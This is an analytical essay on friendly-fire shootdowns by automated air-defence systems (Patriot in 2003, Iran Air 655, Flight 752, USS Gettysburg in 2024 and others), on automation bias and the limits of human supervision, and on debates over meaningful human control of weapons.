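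The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. According to the board, the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had covered generic threats more than false alarms, and taught them to fire early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

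The board describes a crew who decided to fire, which fits semi-automatic mode better than automatic. Hawley blames the Army's faith in automatic mode for both losses in 2003, but he does not say which mode this battery was using. If an operator did authorise the shot, requiring human approval did not prevent the loss of the Tornado.

Commanders then wanted another check before each launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but didn't change the firing mode, so the software could pick a target, but no missile could launch until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the software reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles,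 so the first available launcher fired.

The Patriot crew fired at a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, uses its own seeker as it approaches the target, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. They needed to check whether the track was real. Checking whether it was friendly would not have helped much, because it did not correspond to any aircraft.

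The standby arrangement added a human decision but also made the system more confusing. The same order meant "prepare" to a battery in semi-automatic mode and "fire" to one in automatic mode, and the officer had to remember which mode others had chosen. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

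### What changed on Patriot

After the second loss, the US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery could get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

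The Army also added more oversight to the chain of engagement decisions. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong the most important change, but he thinks the training is still too short. He reports that similar mistakes continued in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

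### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Unlike the Patriot crews, who received wrong information from their equipment, the Vincennes crew had largely correct information and misread it.

The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect an attack. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Intelligence reports had placed Iranian F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Vincennes was also exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late.

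The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded.

| | What Aegis recorded | What some of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A civil code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Height | Climbing steadily, to more than 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |

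The IFF error probably occurred because the operator left an electronic window over Bandar Abbas, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Operators placed this window over a contact to read its transponder code, and it did not follow the aircraft as it moved.

The mistake about height is harder to explain. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to read its height from a small display and compare successive figures. Fogarty's team thought that after the report of an F-14, stress led one operator to unconsciously distort the data to fit an expected attack. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Liebhaber and Feher's participants, in calmer conditions, similarly explained away data that contradicted their first guess.

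Some later analysts suspect a mix-up over track numbers. Two ships had given the airliner different numbers, and the network kept one and reassigned the other to another aircraft. If someone asked about the old number, they may have received data on a US Navy jet descending far away. This would explain the error without unconscious distortion, but nobody has proved it.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time an officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. The crew broadcast warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same contact and judged it was not a threat, so the available data allowed a different conclusion, although the Sides was under less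 pressure.

Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Its inquiry led to a recommendation that the Navy look at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The inquiry also partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a gun battle. The Navy was investigating its own ship, but the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, also found that the airliner had been climbing inside its air corridor and transmitting a civil code.

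### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation, but kept Tehran's main airport open. A few hours later, a short-range Tor-M1 missile vehicle shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after take-off. All 176 people aboard died.

Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the Tor's crew had moved the vehicle without realigning its radar to north. Directions on the display were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so the airliner did not appear to be coming from the airport. The operator tried to report the contact to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired two missiles without the required permission. The first launch came less than a minute after the detection.

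A Canadian government forensic team reviewed the evidence it could obtain and found no sign that Iranian officials had planned the shootdown. It criticised Iran for offering little proof of its account. According to Iran, human error caused the misalignment and a person chose to fire, and automatic fire has not been shown to have played a part.

### The cruiser Gettysburg in December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile missed the other jet by one or two aircraft lengths. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

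Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles that night. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Both jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly" on the ship's system.

Several systems that could have corrected the mistake were faulty. The ship's IFF equipment failed intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours earlier that evening. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank on air power, reports that the Gettysburg deployed with known problems in both of these systems and in Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that lets ships pool radar data.

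TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. It says the investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and thought that action at several levels could have prevented it. In these accounts, the captain chose to fire, so the established role of automation was in identifying the aircraft, not in firing.

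After somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", the responsible watch officer took almost five minutes to order the crew to cease fire. A quicker order would probably not have saved the first jet, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. It might have protected the third jet if the crew had been about to fire again.

The Navy's public explanation emphasizes human failures more than equipment faults. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The training criticism is well founded, since the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the summary does not mention the faulty equipment. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected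 ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

### Friendly fire in 2025 and 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays reports from unnamed sources that a single Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a ground battery, fired three missiles.

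Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) later stated this version as fact. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged and attributes only these three to friendly fire, but does not specify what shot them down. If a fighter pilot shot them down, the case has little to do with automated defences on land or at sea. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites a source who told the Wall Street Journal that Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American troops at a port.

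People have made similar mistakes while looking for drones. In September 2025, Danish soldiers fired at a supposed drone over a military range where they were protecting Ukrainian pilots. They reported an object at 150 to 200 metres, but flight-tracking data showed an airliner passing at 2,800 metres. The army first said that the shooting and the airliner's passage were about ten minutes apart. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, the army later admitted that the soldiers had fired earlier than reported, and that it could not rule out that the airliner was passing at the time. The airliner was not hit.

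UNN's *A Russian Su-35 fighter jet shot down its own helicopter* (2026) reports that on 1 October a Russian fighter crew mistook a Russian helicopter for a drone and killed the three people aboard. UNN is a Ukrainian agency and relies on Russian media and Telegram channels, so the report needs confirmation. Automation has not been shown to have played a part in the Kuwaiti, Danish or Russian case.

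### Where each case went wrong

The table sorts the main failures by type. A dash means that the accounts above do not identify a major failure of that type.

| Case | Identification | Interface | Rules | Training | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Airliner linked to a military IFF code | Large screens did not show climb or descent | – | – | Most warnings on a military frequency |
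| Tornado, 2003 | Jet labelled an anti-radiation missile; no IFF reply | – | Broad criteria for such missiles | Crew taught to fire early and trust the system | Battery's own equipment still in transit |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False ballistic missile track | "Ready" led to automatic fire | Standby combined with automatic mode | Crews taught to trust the system | Order had an effect its sender did not intend |
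| Flight 752, 2020 | Radar misaligned by over 100 degrees | – | Operator fired without permission | – | Message to the coordination centre failed |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets taken for cruise missiles | Crew unaware that IFF had failed | Crew did not follow procedures | Little time with the carrier group | Link 16 faults; calls to cease fire ignored or unheard |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Jets taken for attackers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

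Identification failed in every case, as expected, because crews do not knowingly shoot at friendly aircraft. The other columns are more useful. Each of the first five cases involved at least three types of failure, so people can easily pick the failure that supports their view of automation.

### Too much trust, or too little help

Hawley thinks people trusted the machines too much, and Bode and Watts use such cases to argue that air defence has set a weak norm for human control. The Patriot shootdowns support Hawley's view. A crew that doubted the system's label for the Tornado might have waited, and the British board thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft.

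The shootdown of Iran Air 655 supports the view that better automation could have prevented human errors. The Vincennes had correct altitude data. Software that compared successive readings and displayed "climbing" would have contradicted the crew's most dangerous belief, that the airliner was descending. An automatic alignment check might also have warned the Tor crew in Tehran that their system was misaligned before they fired.

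Automation can be improved, however, without permitting automatic fire. If Aegis had been allowed to fire by itself, its response to Iran Air 655 would have depended on the rules its crew had entered. It might have held fire if those rules had required a military IFF code or a descent, because it had recorded neither for the airliner. Rules that treated every unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile could have led it to fire sooner than Rogers did.

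The Gettysburg case fits both views. Investigators blamed the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, which is misplaced trust in machines. But equipment that worked, or clearly warned the crew when it failed, could also have prevented the mistake. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* overstates this second point when it claims that a working Cooperative Engagement Capability would have removed any chance of friendly fire. Investigators listed a mismatch between IFF data and that network among the faults, and a network can easily spread a wrong identity.

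The cases are good evidence for giving crews more reliable information and clearer warnings of faults. They are much weaker evidence for letting software decide when to fire, and the F/A-18 case is evidence against doing so when friendly aircraft are nearby. But even Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. If the reports from Kuwait and Russia are right, removing automation would not end misidentification.

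### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Patriot's rate of friendly fire in the 2003 war differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. By Hawley's count, 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. The Defense Science Board's task force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

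Both figures are correct. The first is the share of engagements that were mistakes, and the second is the average risk per sortie. The second probably understates the danger to pilots who flew near a Patriot battery, because many of the 41,000 sorties did not pass near one.

The number of sorties also helps explain why mistakes were likely. Patriot engaged only nine real ballistic missiles in that war. If its software had wrongly labelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have added about four false missiles to those nine.

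Two losses are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700, assuming the losses were independent random events. They were not independent, because the crews shared doctrine and training, and commanders changed the procedure after the first loss.

The figures from 2026 are even harder to use. Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion* (2026) reports that American and allied defences intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. The three lost F-15Es equal 0.04% of those 7,500 interceptions, but that is not the error rate of any system, because a fighter pilot may have shot down the jets. The total also leaves out attackers that the defenders missed, and friendly and civilian aircraft that they correctly left alone.

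The public never learns of some errors. Hawley knew of the 1991 near misses only from anecdotes, and if both of the Gettysburg's missiles had missed, there might have been no published investigation. Correct decisions not to fire at an airliner also rarely make the news.

Comparing automatic with manual fire would be harder still, because crews tend to choose automatic mode for the most difficult attacks. If automatic fire led to two mistakes in 100 large raids and manual fire to one in 100 quiet patrols, manual fire might still have done worse in the raids. A fair test would use both modes against the same attacks, with normal civilian and friendly air traffic, and count the people killed by missed attackers as well as those killed by mistaken shots.

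## What supervising operators can and cannot do

A supervisor with a veto has to notice the rare moment when the software is wrong, understand what has happened and stop the system in time. People are bad at this even when they are careful and well motivated. Hawley concludes from his decades of work on Patriot that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

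### Long watches and late returns

Attention fades when nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines late in their patrols. His volunteers watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

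Air defence watches are long, and the events that matter are rare. Suppose the software mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator sees 50 tracks per watch. The operator will then see a mistake about once every 20 watches, and each watch without one will strengthen the belief that the system is always right. After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right time when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

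Hawley points out that operators of automated systems have less to do from moment to moment but more components to monitor, because the systems are more complex. He describes sustained vigilance as hard, stressful mental work, so an operator who appears to be doing nothing may be getting tired.

The minute of panic comes from a different problem, which is that a supervisor who joins late has to work out from the screen where an aircraft came from and what it has done since, while the engagement continues. An operator who had tracked the aircraft by hand would already know this. Hawley reports considerable evidence that people in the supervisor's position are slower to detect a fault and to take the right action.

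How much this matters depends on the time available. Suppose a supervisor needs 15 seconds to reconstruct the situation and 5 to decide. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so they would have had 40 seconds to spare. A Phalanx supervisor facing a fast missile has about 5 seconds between lock-on and the first shot, so the gun would fire while the supervisor was still working out what it was aiming at.

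Over months, operators also lose the skills they would need to take over from the software. Hawley compares them to airline pilots who rely too heavily on automated flight controls and get less practice flying by hand. Operators are supposed to take over when a situation is too unusual for the software, so they face the hardest cases with little recent practice.

### Too much trust and too little

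Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, or to fail to act because the software raised no alert. The second error is harder to study and may be more common in air defence, where the software determines which tracks appear near the top of the list.

More reliable software can make both errors more likely when it fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still make the defence safer overall. Suppose a program makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 tracks and its supervisor catches half of them, which leaves 5. A better program makes 2, but its supervisor has stopped checking carefully and catches only one in ten,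 which leaves 1.8 on average. Fewer mistakes get through, but the supervisor now contributes almost nothing, so an official could no longer accurately cite the supervisor as the main safeguard.

The kind of help the software gives also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some versions of the software only organised the relevant information, and others recommended a decision. Reliable help of either kind made people faster. But when the more reliable software made a mistake, accuracy suffered more if the software had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the data. With less reliable software, both kinds of help harmed performance. The sample is small, but the result supports giving operators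 access to the underlying data, because an operator who sees only "engage track 12" has little to check.

People can also trust a system too little, especially after many false alarms. In the earlier example based on error rates from Kharkiv, only about one hostile label in seven was right. An operator who takes 10 seconds to check each label would spend a minute on false alarms for every 10 seconds spent on a real attacker. The operator may naturally respond by skipping some checks, but skipping half of them at random leaves half of the attackers unchecked too. Retraining the operator to trust the alarms would not help much, because the distrust is justified, so the alarms themselves have to improve.

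Hawley considers excessive distrust a real danger in a saturation attack, because operators who supervise too closely may not give the system the freedom it needs. *What is Human in Judgment?* counts the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a correct machine output. That classification is questionable, because the crew misread or misreported what Aegis had recorded and do not seem to have overruled a clear identification of the aircraft as an airliner.

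### Hawley's case against drills

Hawley thinks that, contrary to common belief, a more automated system often needs more skilled operators. To intervene well, they have to understand how the system works and how its rules lead to a particular action, which is more than they need to know to follow its recommendations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army nevertheless assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training.

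In Hawley's view, the remaining training had the wrong aim. It focused on certifying crews for the duty rota and measured success by whether they carried out set procedures correctly. The Army's board of inquiry later criticised the training's reliance on "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Engineers call software brittle if it handles expected situations well and unusual ones badly. Hawley argues that drills make operators brittle in the same way, so the crew is likely to fail in the same situations as the software and is of little use as a safeguard.

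Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. He says developers and users have been content to claim that they meet the legal and doctrinal requirement for "positive human control" if there is "a warm body" at the controls.

He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, and to practise on difficult cases that stretch their understanding. He also wants developers to test how people work with a system while there is still time to change the design. He writes that most such testing in American defence procurement comes just before formal milestones, when the design is nearly complete. His models are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where staff remain alert to small signs of trouble. He does not think Patriot units meet this standard, partly because the Army moves people to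 other jobs before they become proficient.

Hawley recommends longer and better training, but he also writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system. If the limits on human attention are as severe as he says, training may reduce the problem without solving it. He relies on long experience and a reading of the research, and does not compare crews trained in different ways. He says that specialists like him can predict the kinds of mistakes crews will make, but not how many or when. This evidence is enough to justify changing the training, but not to estimate how much safer the change would make anyone.

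### Two experiments on aircraft identification

The largest experiment on the subject, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

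Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. After AI advice, their likelihood of switching depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who trust AI too much because they know only a little about it, while people who know more have learned its limits. Harder rounds also raised the rate of switching by three to four percentage points.

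This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. The researchers counted every change of answer, including those from wrong to right, so 25% is not an error rate. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. People who are barely doing better than guessing have good reason to accept advice from a well-tested program. The drop among the best informed also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

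*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they isolated rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice and the image was clear enough for participants to check it. Using a model, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% interval 4.4–12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the survey group (15.0–21.3%). The intervals do not overlap.

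The study also gives lower figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds when the advice was correct. Even the higher figures probably leave out some harm, because participants who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it, but wrong advice may have made them more confident in it.

The finding on distrust is more doubtful. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people were far more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. But the 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which implies about 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those where the participant had already answered correctly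 and had nothing to change. People who agreed with the AI from the start would then count as having rejected its advice.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the instructions described the adviser as well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. The "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the description was no guide to accuracy. The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested system more would be sensible outside the laboratory, but a manufacturer's claims about a real system could mislead a crew as the description misled the cadets.

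### What students and civilians can show about crews

The cadets resemble future officers more than the public does, but they are not air defence operators. They came from one compulsory course, and 236 of the 529 the researchers contacted completed the survey. Their training may not explain why their results differed from the public's. They were more likely to be men and to be studying science or engineering, and they took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish what caused the difference.

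The task itself is a larger problem. Participants knew that a question was coming every few seconds, so the task could not measure vigilance. They made their own judgement before they saw any advice, whereas an operator often sees the software's label first. They worked alone and never had to take over an engagement in progress. The researchers also note that they could not test whether people fail to act when the software raises no alert. The two experiments therefore provide evidence about how people respond to explicit advice on a single object, but very little about how a crew performs during a night watch.

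It is hard to guess whether real conditions would make the results better or worse. An operator who may kill 200 people has a strong reason to check, but the next missile may kill the operator if they wait. Evidence from military personnel suggests that experience does not remove the basic fault. The experienced naval personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's research stuck to their first guesses, and the Patriot crews of 2003 were trained soldiers.

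Operators sometimes trust a system too much because they were instructed to, rather than because of bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes this point about procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a procedure is obeying orders, and whoever wrote it made the mistake. The Patriot crews' training to trust the system fits this description well.

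The same disagreement has arisen over Lavender, software that Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites reporting by +972 Magazine that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect, and attributes the system's use to the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If that is right, a better display would have changed little, because the operators were applying the commanders' standard.

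### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that people had caught a machine's error after several other people missed it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act on it.

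According to other outlets' summaries of CNN's story, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about information on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce the report and that its central claim was false.

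CNN's sources did not name those officials, and Keating notes that the story does not make clear how they found the error. The reports also differ on who combined the secret intercepts with public information. In the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the chatbot a mixture of the two, while in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined them itself. In the first version, the analyst had all the evidence and could have checked the answer against it. In the second, the analyst may never have seen some of what the answer was based on.

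Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but nobody has published what the analyst did to check the answer or how much time the analyst had. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source.

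The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Ynetnews observes that decision-makers are used to treating reports in the standard format as reliable. The official format made a chatbot's answer look like the work of a trained analyst, when the same answer on a screen might have prompted questions. Similarly, in air defence, one ship's software can label a track "hostile" and the network can pass that label to other ships, whose crews may not know whether a person has confirmed it.

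The case is evidence that human checking can work, since there was no boarding, but also that it may come very late. There was time to check only because an operation against a ship takes a while to prepare. A battery crew with 30 seconds would not have had time for that closer look. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement of what a boarding might have led to. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

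One caught error also does not show how often people catch such errors. A source told CNN that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and there is no public count of how many went unnoticed.

### What the remedies cost

Most proposals for improving supervision take up some of the time operators have for supervising. The table shows the effect on an operator who needs 10 seconds per track during a five-minute raid. The added times are rough assumptions, except for the seven seconds, which is the shorter of the two time limits in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment.

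| Remedy | Added time | Tracks decided in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 |
| A 12-word reason beside each recommendation | 3 seconds per track | 23 |
| Operator's own judgement before seeing the software's | 7 seconds per track | 17 |
| Adaptive division of tasks, with two handovers | 5 seconds per handover | 29, plus those the software handles |
| More realistic training | None during the raid | 30, perhaps with fewer mistakes |
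| Two operators who coordinate | 2 seconds per track | 50 between them |

Showing the software's confidence and reasons is the easiest change to make to the display. A number such as "70% hostile" is useful only if about 70% of the tracks with that score turn out to be hostile. The cadets' response to an uninformative label suggests that people may rely on such statements without being able to test them. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which *What is Human in Judgment?* cites, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A short list of the cues that do not fit the recommendation may be more useful than a list of those that do. For the Tornado, such a list might have read "course and speed also fit a returning aircraft".

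According to the same review, the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. The strictest version hides the recommendation until the operator has made a judgement. This stops the software from supplying the first guess, but the operator may then cling to a mistaken guess of their own. It is also slow. At seven seconds each, judging 60 drones would take seven minutes, which is longer than the raid, and the operator would still have to consider the software's answers. Requiring this check only for the six tracks where a mistaken shot would do most harm would reduce the time to 42 seconds.

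A second person checking a decision can easily make the same mistake as the first if both are looking at the same information. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire on the wrong location and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped, although he opposes letting it make the decision. In air defence, a second check is worth the time mainly if it uses different evidence, such as a flight plan or a call to the control tower. A call could take 20 seconds or more, so it suits slow drones much better than missiles.

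With an adaptive division of tasks, the software takes on more work as a raid grows and hands it back to the operators when the pace slows. In principle this keeps them busy on quiet watches and protects them from overload. But after each change the crew must know which tasks are now theirs, and confusion over modes contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. The recent experiments with a simulated radar display and varying workloads had too few participants to show how a crew would cope with such changes in combat. Hawley's complaint about Patriot's automatic mode suggests a more modest approach, which is to give operators more points at which they can influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

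Realistic training takes up no time during an attack. It would have to include false tracks, failed transponders and friendly aircraft that look hostile, because operators may otherwise first encounter a serious mistake in combat. The Army has added some such cases to Patriot training since 2003, but Hawley warns that simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which skill matters most. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A battery could run similar tests on a training console that cannot launch anything. On a live console, even a harmless test could use up seconds that the crew needed for a real missile, or teach them to dismiss a real missile as a test.

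Giving each operator fewer tracks is the most dependable way to create time for judgement, if there are enough trained people. But it does not improve vigilance, because an operator with fewer tracks has even less to do on a quiet night. Shorter turns at the screen would help operators stay vigilant. If operators changed every 30 minutes, a post staffed around the clock would need 48 handovers a day, compared with three for eight-hour shifts. At one minute each, the handovers would take 48 minutes a day, and during each one the operator at the screen would have only just sat down.

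## Standards of meaningful human control applied to defence

If a supervisor has five seconds to stop a gun, it is fair to ask whether anyone controls it. Most writers on this question call the standard a weapon has to meet "meaningful human control". They disagree about what it requires, especially about whether a person must exercise control at the moment of firing or can do so beforehand.

### From a campaign paper to a standard

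Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the term, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, found an earlier use in an article on robotic warfare from 2001–02.

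The first campaigners distinguished between kinds of automatic weapon. In its April 2013 press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, Article 36 acknowledged that some weapons in service already made the final choice of target. It reserved the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that would also have greater autonomy of movement. A gun bolted to a ship's deck does not fit that description, but an interceptor drone that steers itself to its target comes closer.

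The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token control. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, turned this into two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that someone who presses "fire" in response to a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

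Article 36's summary of the 2016 paper lists four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Roff and Moyes wanted mechanisms for control before, during and after a weapon's use, rather than relying on the operator alone.

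The 2013 wording left unclear what counts as an individual attack, which matters a great deal in air defence. Suppose a captain switches a ship's gun to automatic and it destroys three missiles in one night. If each interception is an attack, there may have been three attacks that nobody decided on. If the whole night counts as one attack, the captain decided on it by switching the gun to automatic.

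### A gun at sea and a battery over a city

Two cases show how the rival accounts differ. In the first, a ship on the open sea has its gun in automatic mode. The captain switched it on at dusk, after checking that no friendly aircraft were due and that no civil air route passed nearby, and will switch it off at dawn. The gun fires at anything fast and low that heads for the ship. A sailor at a console can stop it, but has only 5 to 16 seconds between lock-on and the first shot, depending on the missile's speed.

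In the second case, a counter-drone battery defends a city with a working airport. It fires automatically at whatever its learned classifier labels a drone. Sixty drones arrive over five minutes while airliners are landing. One operator has a veto but needs 10 seconds to check each track, so half of the drones go unchecked. The battery has no data on what lies beneath its targets.

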